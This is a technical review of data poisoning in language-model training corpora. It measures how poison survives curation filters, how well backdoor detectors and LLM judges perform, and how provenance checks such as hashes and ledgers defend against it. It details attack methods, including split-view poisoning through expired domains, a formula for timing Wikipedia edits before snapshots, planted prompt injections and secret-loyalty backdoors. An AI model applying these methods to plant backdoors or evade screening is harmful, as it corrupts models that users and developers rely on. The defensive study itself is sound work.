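The service's text passes the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than the unfiltered crawl does, largely because it is in English, while only 28% of the crawl sample is. Most of the service's text that the pipelines remove fails a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule removes genuine technical documentation even more often. None of the pipelines removes the text for being wrong. DCLM's quality classifier, applied on its own, accepts 43% of the service's text but only 11% of real English pages from the crawl. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a programming model, accepts 93.6% of the service's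 code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, but the service's code would reach that pipeline only if somebody uploaded it to public repositories.

The same text is about 500 times as likely to survive C4's filtering as DCLM's. HalfLife's 5.5% figure therefore applies to Dolma 3's filters and could be far off for another corpus.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the output of such tools in real crawls. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve this output, and none from five others. The backdoor threshold of 250 documents doesn't apply to them, because they don't share a trigger or teach a common behaviour.

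To find out whether any of this text had reached a released corpus, the researchers searched the part of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 pages from one of the traps. They found one of those pages among more than 443 million documents, with a timestamp that matched the crawl record to the second. Their reconstructed pipeline passes 3% of the archived pages from that trap, which predicts about one survivor out of 36. The simulated survival rate therefore matched the result in a real corpus, though one page is weak evidence. The search could not have found the poisoning service's output, because the service launched after the last crawl in that version of FineWeb.

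Other sites contain instructions addressed to AI systems, such as telling them to ignore their earlier instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and confirmed 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages. Site operators wrote 81% of them, and more than half of those were in the headers a server sends with a page, which text extraction ignores. Only 220 came from users, in comments and similar posts. Most of these instructions are meant for models that read the page while browsing, and finding them in a raw crawl does not show that any reached a training corpus. The search also relied on tell-tale phrases, so it would have missed a false claim planted in an ordinary comment.

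### Propaganda and state media

Propaganda is closer to belief manipulation, and there is much more of it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) measured how many pages in Common Crawl came from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in bulk. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, believes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. Common Crawl contained 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. As DFRLab acknowledges, their presence does not prove that any model trained on them.

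DFRLab looked for stronger evidence by giving Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. Most of the Pravda pages are too recent for that model, so the researchers used older material. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The model very probably trained on that text, though perhaps from a copy on another site. It did not reproduce articles from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. But models memorise mainly text that is repeated in their training data, so we can't infer from this failure whether Meta's filters removed the pages.

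In one informal count of the Pravda network in a filtered dataset, Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* found about 29,000 matching documents in Nvidia's Nemotron, with more per million in the high-quality part than in the low-quality part. The count is unreliable because it goes by domain name, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers called Pravda. About two thirds of the matches in Common Crawl were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% of the matching documents are hardcore propaganda.

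Researchers have searched released corpora and confirmed that they contain state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, compared the addresses of pages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2 with a list of state media websites. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing copies across the two corpora. These articles made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages from each crawl, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. All of them had passed the corpora's filters, as fluent news writing would be expected to. The list includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so this is not a count of propaganda. In Uyghur, about 59% of the state media pages came from outlets under state control.

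Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for state media by its wording rather than its web address. They compared the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a released dataset, with newspaper articles that followed government scripts and with articles from a Communist Party study app. According to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a document counted as a match if its five-word sequences were similar enough to those of one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The share was 24% among documents that mention the party's plenary meetings.

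Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested the developers' models for memorised text. Given the first half of a 20-word phrase typical of this material, the models completed it between 3% and almost 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included this material. They also continued pre-training a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on scripted articles. After it had trained on 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

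Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, a side effect of text that the state wrote for human readers. But a government that wanted to influence models deliberately could already get text into the corpus. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would leave most of the copied text in place.

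## How does screening aimed at poison work, and how well?

Curation misses poison that reads like ordinary prose because no step of the pipeline tests for it, so screening adds a test. In most versions, a program gives each document a suspicion score, and the developer removes every document that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of poisoned documents caught) but also the false-positive rate (the share of clean documents wrongly flagged).

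Detectors differ mainly in what they score. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on fine-tuning or image datasets with thousands of examples, while a pre-training corpus has hundreds of millions of documents or more.

### Odd words

If a backdoor depends on one rare word, that word appears in every poisoned document and hardly anywhere else. A word-frequency screen counts each word *w* in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset that the developer believes is clean, then compares the two:

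$$r(w) = \frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the suspect data}}{\max(1,\ \text{count of } w \text{ in the reference data})}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. The screen flags documents that contain words with a high ratio.

Draganov and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning data. They used Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, as the reference and set the threshold so that the screen would flag 5% of Dolly, a second public set. On a known backdoor dataset whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick", the screen caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On a clean dataset of their own, it flagged 3.6% of the examples.

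A web corpus is harder to screen this way. If 250 documents each contain the trigger once and an equally large reference corpus lacks the word, the ratio is 250. But many new product names, usernames, part numbers and misspellings also have high ratios, because they appear in hundreds of documents in the crawl and in no older reference. The method also can't detect a trigger that is an ordinary word, or poison that is a false claim in everyday vocabulary.

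ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for words that don't fit their surroundings, so it needs no reference dataset. It deletes each word $x_i$ from a text *x* in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \setminus x_i)$$

Deleting a misplaced word from a short text lowers its perplexity sharply. With the same rough figures as before (a perplexity of 20 for ordinary text and 50,000 for a random token), a 15-token sentence containing one random token has a perplexity of about 34, and deleting the token brings it back to 20. In the 1,300-token home-server guide, the same token raises the perplexity only from 20 to 20.1, so the test has to run on sentences or short passages. It also requires a new perplexity calculation for every word deleted.

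*Cordyceps* (2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, shows how a defender can choose the threshold. For each of 500 clean examples, the researchers recorded the largest fall caused by deleting any one word. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values for a 5% false-positive rate and at the 90th for 10%. A developer who used the 5% setting would lose 13 million clean documents out of 260 million. A rate of one false alarm per million documents would require a calibration set of several million, because 500 examples are too few to estimate such a rare event.

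### Perplexity and training loss

A simpler method is to rank whole examples by perplexity and drop the highest-scoring ones. This should catch gibberish, but fluent poison can score lower than clean text. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) found this in fine-tuning data with three scoring models. The attack had added a copy of the original instruction to each poisoned input, and repeated text is easy to predict.

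A second fine-tuning study, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), measured how this affects recall. It scored examples with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and allowed a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The screen caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples written for the MMLU benchmark, and none of those whose trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed string. This was worse than chance, since deleting 5% of the data at random would have caught about 5% of the poison.

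Training loss is closely related to perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, but it comes from the model being trained on the suspect data. In 2023, Wan and colleagues proposed dropping the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns its ordinary tasks much faster than it learns the poisoned behaviour.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested the idea against an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group of people. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Dropping the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as dropping half at random would. The defender would throw away nearly 5,000 clean examples to remove 48 of the 100 poisoned ones. Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the poison was easy to learn because the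 model already knew how to refuse.

High-loss filtering also found few of the poisoned examples in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where the poison tended to have a lower loss than the clean data. A defender could remove the lowest-loss examples instead, but would have to know in advance whether the poison has a high or low loss, and that probably depends on the attack. No model can learn to predict random tokens, so gibberish documents should keep a high loss throughout training, but a fixed malicious command becomes easy to predict as soon as the model has learned the backdoor.

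### Outliers in a model's representations

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called a representation. Once a network has learned a backdoor, the trigger strongly affects its output, so poisoned examples may have unusual representations even if they look normal to a reader. Several detectors search for such outliers:

- Activation clustering divides the representations into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect.
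- An isolation forest cuts the data at random values again and again. A point that ends up alone after only a few cuts counts as an outlier.
- Spectral signatures, and a later refinement called SPECTRE, look for outliers along the direction in which the representations vary most.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the spectral method for image classifiers. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Then, for all *n* examples with the same label, the defender computes the mean representation $\hat{R}$ and the direction *v* along which the representations spread out most (the top singular vector of the centred representations). The outlier score of example $x_i$ is

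$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

If the defender thinks a label has at most *k* poisoned examples, the method removes the 1.5*k* examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

The screen worked well on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 per label. Adding 250 poisoned images to one label was enough to make the network misclassify more than 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After screening, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

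Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is sure to separate the two populations. Let ε be the poisoned fraction, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the mean representations of clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The two means have to be at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.05, this minimum distance is about 11σ. For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, ε is about 0.00000096 and the minimum distance is about 2,500σ.

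That would require the poison to be about forty times farther out than a typical clean document. In a representation with 4,096 numbers, the root-mean-square distance of clean documents from their mean is at most about 64σ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to minimize its constant, so the method could succeed at shorter distances. But a better proof would not remove the dependence on ε, which comes from how the method works. A small group at distance Δ from the rest adds about εΔ² to the variance in its direction. At a distance of 100σ, our 250 documents would add only 1% of σ², so the direction of greatest variance would probably reflect something else, such as the difference between prose and code. Activation clustering has a similar problem, because splitting a corpus into two groups will hardly ever separate the poison from everything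 else.

SPECTRE partly solves this. It estimates the spread of the clean data with a method that outliers cannot easily distort, then rescales the representations so that clean data vary about equally in all directions. This makes a small excess of variation in one direction easier to see. In image experiments, SPECTRE removed backdoors that the plain spectral method left in place.

The outlier methods can also fail when the poison is plentiful. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), again on images, tested poison designed to be close to clean images of the target class. The researchers applied the spectral screen to the class known to be poisoned and let it remove 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. For most of the class pairs tested, it removed none of the poisoned images, and for one pair it removed almost half of them.

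The spectral method is also hard to apply to pre-training data because it handles one label at a time, and web pages have no labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a version for code models that has the same limitation. A developer could group web pages by topic instead. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one group of about 5,000, the required distance would be back at 11σ. An attacker can prevent this by writing about many subjects. Hu and colleagues generated their poison from a list of 10,000 topics.

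The second difficulty is that the network has to learn the backdoor before its representations can reveal the poison. When Tran and colleagues applied their method to the raw images instead, the signal was too weak to detect. Draganov and colleagues ran all four outlier methods on representations from a general-purpose text-embedding model, and their covert attack survived every one. But that model had never trained on the poison, so the result is weaker evidence against the original method, which examines a network that has learned the backdoor.

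A developer using the original method would have to train one model on the suspect corpus to screen it, then train another on what remained. The first model could be small. Training a 600M model on the 13B model's full 260 billion tokens would take about 5% of the computing power the 13B model needs. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would still teach the small model the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues trained their 600M models on far fewer clean tokens than that.

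### Influence on the trained model

A detector could also measure what each document does to the model. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if training had left out document *z*:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss on an example rises fastest, and the matrix *H* describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. A negative value means the model would do better on the test example without the document. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute exactly, so practical versions use approximations.

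Documents that make the model worse at ordinary tasks should stand out in this calculation. Because backdoor documents don't make it worse, Tran and colleagues say that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors. Hu and colleagues saw no drop in their pre-training experiments, where the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%.

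To find a backdoor using influence scores, the defender needs a test example that contains the trigger, but a defender who knows the trigger can search the corpus for it directly. Influence scores look more useful against belief manipulation, where the effect is visible without a trigger. If a finished model praises one brand of printer suspiciously often, its developer could look for the documents that did most to raise the probability of that answer. Each document's score may still be small, because one poisoned document out of 250 probably makes little difference by itself.

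### A language model as judge

The remaining approach is to have a language model read the data and flag suspicious examples. For the basic version of their judge, Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples and list any suspicious themes, then remove every example in the dataset that matched the list. For a stronger version, they gave the judge a full description of the attack. They also strengthened the word-frequency screen by using a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference.

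The table shows results on attacks from earlier work, all on fine-tuning data. The Hitler set consists of facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona, and the dishes set comes from the same line of research. The encoded answers are harmless multiple-choice responses that carry a hidden code.

| Dataset (version of the screens) | Word frequency: poison caught | Word frequency: clean flagged | Judge: poison caught | Judge: clean flagged |
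|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data (basic) | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |
| "BadMagick" backdoor (basic) | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Hitler persona (stronger) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes (stronger) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoded answers (stronger) | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

Both basic screens catch all of an overt backdoor. The judge's 6.0% false-positive rate on that dataset is less bad than it looks, because the examples it wrongly flagged were misaligned even though they lacked the trigger. The stronger judge has far fewer false positives, probably because it is given a description of the attack, although the datasets also differ. Real defenders rarely have such a description. The same methods caught less than 6% of Draganov and colleagues' own covert poison.

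The basic judge would also need a different first step for pre-training data. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including any of them, so the sample would almost never contain the theme the judge needs to list. A developer would have to write the list based on known attacks.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, show that a judge's ability to detect poison depends heavily on what it checks. In their attack, the attacker contributes fine-tuning examples in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the assistant supplies one. This trains the model to reveal questions that other people contributed. The researchers mixed 100 such examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. They asked the judge whether each example fitted the task, responded properly, was safe, protected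 confidential information and respected safeguards. A request for a maths question breaks none of these rules, and the judge caught 4.1% of the poison. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, slightly below the 1.9% expected from picking at random.

The study also tested three detectors built to find anomalous text, applying each to the instructions, the responses and the two together. Counting the judge, five of the ten configurations found no poison. The best was CVDD, which learns a description of normal text and flags departures from it. Run on the responses alone, it caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of what it flagged was poisoned. DATE, which trains itself on word- and sentence-level tasks, caught slightly more of the poison, 40%, when run on the instructions, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned.

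### What false positives cost at the scale of a corpus

No one seems to have published a test of a screen aimed at poison on a full pre-training corpus. Hu and colleagues recommend screening for poison, but their experiments focus on the attack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues come closest. They tested three published poisoning attacks against pre-training filters, but the filters were ones used for ordinary curation.

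The best available estimate therefore comes from applying the rates measured on fine-tuning data to a corpus. If a fraction π of the documents is poisoned, and a screen has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table assumes 250 poisoned documents among 260 million and a screen that catches all of them. The reading time assumes one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

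| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% (basic judge) | 20.3 million | 1 in 81,000 | 169 years |
| 3.6% (word frequency) | 9.4 million | 1 in 37,000 | 78 years |
| 0.07% (judge told of the attack) | 182,000 | 1 in 730 | 1.5 years |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 1 in 2 | 8.5 hours |

A developer who uses the screen only to remove documents can sometimes tolerate 9.4 million false positives. Deleting the flagged documents unread shrinks the corpus by 3.6%, far less than most ordinary curation steps do. But a word-frequency screen flags unusual vocabulary, so it would probably remove a disproportionate amount of text about new technical subjects or in small languages. A developer can check for this by comparing the topics and languages of the deleted documents with those of the rest.

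Some screens flag too many documents even for removal to be practical. Dropping the half of the corpus with the highest loss, as in the test by Al Mamun and colleagues, would delete 130 million documents and leave about half the poison.

Investigation needs much higher precision, because someone has to read the flagged documents to learn what a developer may want to know, such as who planted the poison, what the trigger is and whether earlier models trained on it. At a precision of 1 in 37,000, almost all of what they read would be clean. Because the gibberish backdoor needs more than 100 documents with the same trigger, investigators could narrow the search by grouping documents by the word that got them flagged and ignoring words found in only a few. This would work for a fixed rare string, but not for a false claim that each document words differently.

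Even a measured false-positive rate of zero is weak evidence when screening 260 million documents. In each test on encoded answers, the judge flagged none of 1,035 clean examples. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 0.29% would still produce that result about one time in twenty, and at that rate it would wrongly flag roughly 750,000 documents.

### Paying for it with staged filters

A small classifier can score a whole corpus with little compute. At the speed of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, 260 billion tokens would take about 100 hours on one H100 processor.

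A language model used as a judge costs much more. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter of the judge, and training on it takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If the judge has $P_j$ parameters, the trained model has *P*, and both process each token once, the judge's share of the training cost is

$$\frac{2P_j}{6P} = \frac{P_j}{3P}$$

Running an 8B judge on every document would add about 21% to the compute needed to train a 13B model. If a lightweight first stage passed on only the most suspicious 5% of documents, the judge would add about 1%. These percentages would be smaller for a larger model, because the judge can stay the same size.

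O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous knowledge out of pre-training data, and Draganov and colleagues cite this as evidence that filtering at this stage can steer a model's alignment. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is easier than screening for poison, because the filter's designers know which subjects they want to remove.

Staging also lowers recall. A poisoned document is removed only if both stages flag it, so two stages that each catch 95% of the poisoned documents they receive catch about 90% together. If the attacker placed 250 documents, about 24 remain, too few for the gibberish backdoor. If the attacker placed 10,000, about 975 remain, more than enough. False-positive rates also multiply, provided the two stages make unrelated mistakes. A first stage that flags 5% of clean documents and a judge that flags 7.8% of those would together delete 0.39% of clean documents,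 or about a million. The judge checks only the documents that the first stage flags, so developers should set the first stage's threshold low and leave most of the false positives for the judge to clear.

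## How far can a defender rely on where text came from?

Screening tests a document's words, which a careful attacker can choose. The attacker has less control over provenance, the record of where a document came from, when, and who could have changed it. If someone adds a poisoned paragraph to an existing guide to home servers, the paragraph may read well, but the page no longer matches the version the crawler saved last year.

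### Pages that change after someone lists them

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because republishing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users have to download the images themselves, perhaps years after the maintainer collected them. If a listed domain has since expired, an attacker can buy it and serve something else from the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) called this split-view poisoning. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and priced the expired ones. Five of the ten datasets are shown here.

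| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on release because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some domains had already lapsed.

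To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this, and found none.

Text corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma 3 are less exposed to this attack because they distribute the text itself. An expired domain is still useful to an attacker because the next crawl may visit its old addresses.

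### Exact hashes

The standard remedy is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each item along with its address. The downloader hashes what arrives and discards it if the two hashes differ. With a function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make different content with the same hash.

Harmless changes to an image also make it fail a hash check. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new one from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, re-encoded or otherwise altered the other 1.8 million, so requiring an exact match would have discarded 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image changes little, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft poisoned images that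 still match.

Six of the ten datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users would rather have the extra data. Reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked such checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first published their findings.

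Live web pages would probably fail an exact hash check even more often than images do, since a new date or a changed list of related articles is enough to alter the hash. Hashes work much better on files that a developer has already stored, because those files shouldn't change. In either case, a matching hash shows only that the content is the same as before, so a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer first saved it will pass the check.

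### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and publishes snapshots instead. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process reaches an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

In 2022 the process ran on the 1st and 20th of each month for English Wikipedia. It took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore use the previous run to predict when the process would reach article *i*:

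$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start time of the current run, which Wikimedia announced live, and the bracketed term is the time the previous run took to reach the article. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may be gone by then. If the attacker edits every article in the set *D*, each at its predicted time plus an adjustment *a*, the share of edits that get in is at least

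$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(i, a)\big) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{t}_i + a \leq t_i^{\text{low}}\big]$$

where $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the chance that someone reverts the edit first, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ is the earliest time at which the process could have reached the article. The last factor is 1 if the edit is early enough and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of *a*, the result was 6.5%. The researchers calculated this from Wikipedia's edit history and made no edits themselves.

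The 6.5% is a share of documents, not tokens. Nobody could poison that much of Wikipedia, because rate limits and bans would stop an attacker who tried to edit every article. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. At that rate, 250 successful edits would take about 3,800 attempts, before any curation. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Their snapshots were generally smaller and more predictable.

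Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikimedia could visit the articles in random order during a snapshot run, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much of the run. They estimated that this would protect about 90% of articles, given a 24-hour run and an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply any reversions that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

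The second estimate looks too optimistic, because it counts only edits that somebody eventually reverted. It leaves out bad edits that nobody noticed, so the share of all bad edits caught within a day must be lower than 90%. Attackers can also choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or use several accounts to restore a reverted edit.

Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. It has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. A developer confirmed on Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's public task tracker, that the team had removed the mid-month run due on 20 January 2026. The new exports come from a central table of wiki content, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives reliable service as the reason for the move. Wikimedia now lists the old snapshots as deprecated. The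 6.5% estimate describes the old process and may not apply to the new one.

A developer can apply a delay even if Wikimedia doesn't add one. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the developer can take a snapshot that is a few weeks old, check the later edits, and drop any passage that editors soon removed.

### Trusted sites and untrusted comments

A simple way to use provenance is to train only on sites the developer trusts, or give them more weight. Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted domains ad hoc for a dataset as broad as Common Crawl. An allowlist short enough for people to check would also exclude most of the web. A longer one would have to include sites such as Reddit and GitHub, where the site's good reputation is weak evidence that any one contributor can be trusted.

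Carlini and colleagues also suggest requiring agreement between sites, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many of them. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. For text, this could backfire, because the Pravda network already publishes in bulk across many sites, while an original and accurate article may exist on only one.

Graf and colleagues propose treating different parts of a page differently, although they have not tested this. Comment-aware extraction would remove comments before the page enters the rest of the pipeline, or put them through separate, stricter filters. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages where they found comment software, so a tool that recognised WordPress comment sections would cover most of those pages. Their second proposal, provenance-aware filtering, would flag or downweight whole pages that let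 anyone post without an account. Going by their samples, such pages make up about 0.8% of the crawl, so a developer could drop them all and lose little text.

Neither proposal works well for forums, where users post almost everything. Removing all of it would lose many useful explanations, but a developer could keep forum posts and screen them more heavily.

Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and removing repetitive comments. This reduces the number of pages open to an attacker, but developers can't control whether owners do it.

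### Comparing a page across crawls

Graf and colleagues' third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat new user comments as riskier. A developer could use the same method to find a paragraph added to an old article.

Web images change far too often for a change alone to be a useful warning of poisoning. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release with a download from nine months later, about 183 million images had changed. Of the 5.6 million domains, 4.2 million hosted at least one changed image. The researchers then looked for domains that had also changed owner. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and its new owner was serving adverts. They found two more using exact hashes, but both were false alarms.

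The combined test is precise, but it only catches attackers who buy a domain, not those who hack a site, post comments, or change pages they already own. A developer worried about those attacks could keep the older version of each page, or wait until new text has lasted through several crawls. Dolma 3's deduplication does the opposite and keeps the most recently crawled copy. That makes sense for keeping the text up to date, since waiting would mean training on older news and software documentation.

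### Records that an insider can't quietly change

All the checks so far happen before or during curation, so they miss documents that an insider adds afterwards. To catch these, a developer needs a record of everything the model is supposed to train on, kept in a form that makes later changes visible.

The US National Security Agency recommends such a record in joint guidance with other agencies, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The guidance describes a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but whose old entries they can't alter unnoticed. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

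$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the record for document *i*, which holds details such as its address, crawl date, processing history and a hash of its text, and the double bar means joining the two pieces of data. Changing one record changes its hash and every hash after it, so anyone who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the change unless the insider can replace that copy too. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of 260 million documents takes only about 8 gigabytes.

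The ledger helps only if it matches what the model trains on. An insider who can feed extra files to the training job can bypass the ledger without altering it. The training software therefore has to check each document against the ledger when reading it, and someone other than the insider has to control that check. An insider with permission to add data could also log poisoned documents openly. The ledger wouldn't stop this, but it would show who added them.

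Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, treats records of where text came from as a central defence against secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty works covertly for a particular person or group. The note covers attacks by employees, by foreign powers that have hacked the developer, and by misaligned AI systems. Forethought expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research.

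Forethought's note compares three levels of security. At the lowest, a company only audits its trained models, and Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at this level now. The next level also prevents anyone from swapping an audited model for another, and the highest adds tamper-proof tracking of all training data. Forethought expects the middle level to eventually be insufficient, because auditors would have to find a hidden behaviour without knowing what the model had trained on. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and Forethought proposes testing it with contests between attackers and defenders, partly because companies would need to start building the tracking systems well before they needed them.

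Tracking where text came from also matters for text produced during training. Someone with access to a half-trained model might be able to use its weights to design harmless-looking documents that push it towards a secret loyalty. Forethought suggests adding data generated midway through training only after tracking and vetting its origin.

A good record of where text came from lets an investigator who finds one poisoned document look for others. If the investigator found the bad paragraph in the home-server guide, for example, the record would show which other documents came from the same site or person, which of them survived curation, and which models trained on them. The company has to save the text as well as the hashes, because a hash can confirm that a known document was in the corpus but can't be searched for a newly discovered trigger. It also has to keep each document linked to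 its source through deduplication and rewriting.

### What is advice and what is required

The NSA wrote its guidance with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Besides the ledger, the guidance recommends using authoritative sources where possible, checking datasets before taking them in, and having people sign any changes they make. It also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data, but such a certificate offers little protection against undiscovered poison.

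All of this is advice, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, not for companies that pre-train models on the web. Those companies would find the advice to prefer authoritative sources hard to follow for more than a small part of the corpus.

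The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. It does not prescribe hashes, ledgers or any other particular method.

### Text that was hostile from the start

Suppose, as in the original example, that the attacker runs the site with the home-server guide and the poisoned paragraph was there from the first day. The domain has never changed hands, the page has no comments, and its hash is the same in every crawl. A perfect ledger would record all this correctly, and the page would still pass every check described above, because each one detects only a change or an untrusted contributor.

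Waiting before collecting a page doesn't help much either. On Wikipedia, a delay gives moderators time to find a bad edit, but only the owner moderates a private website. Even on Wikipedia, a subtle false statement may survive for years if it looks reasonable to editors. Checking the publisher doesn't help much with state media, since their articles often do come from the publisher named on the page.

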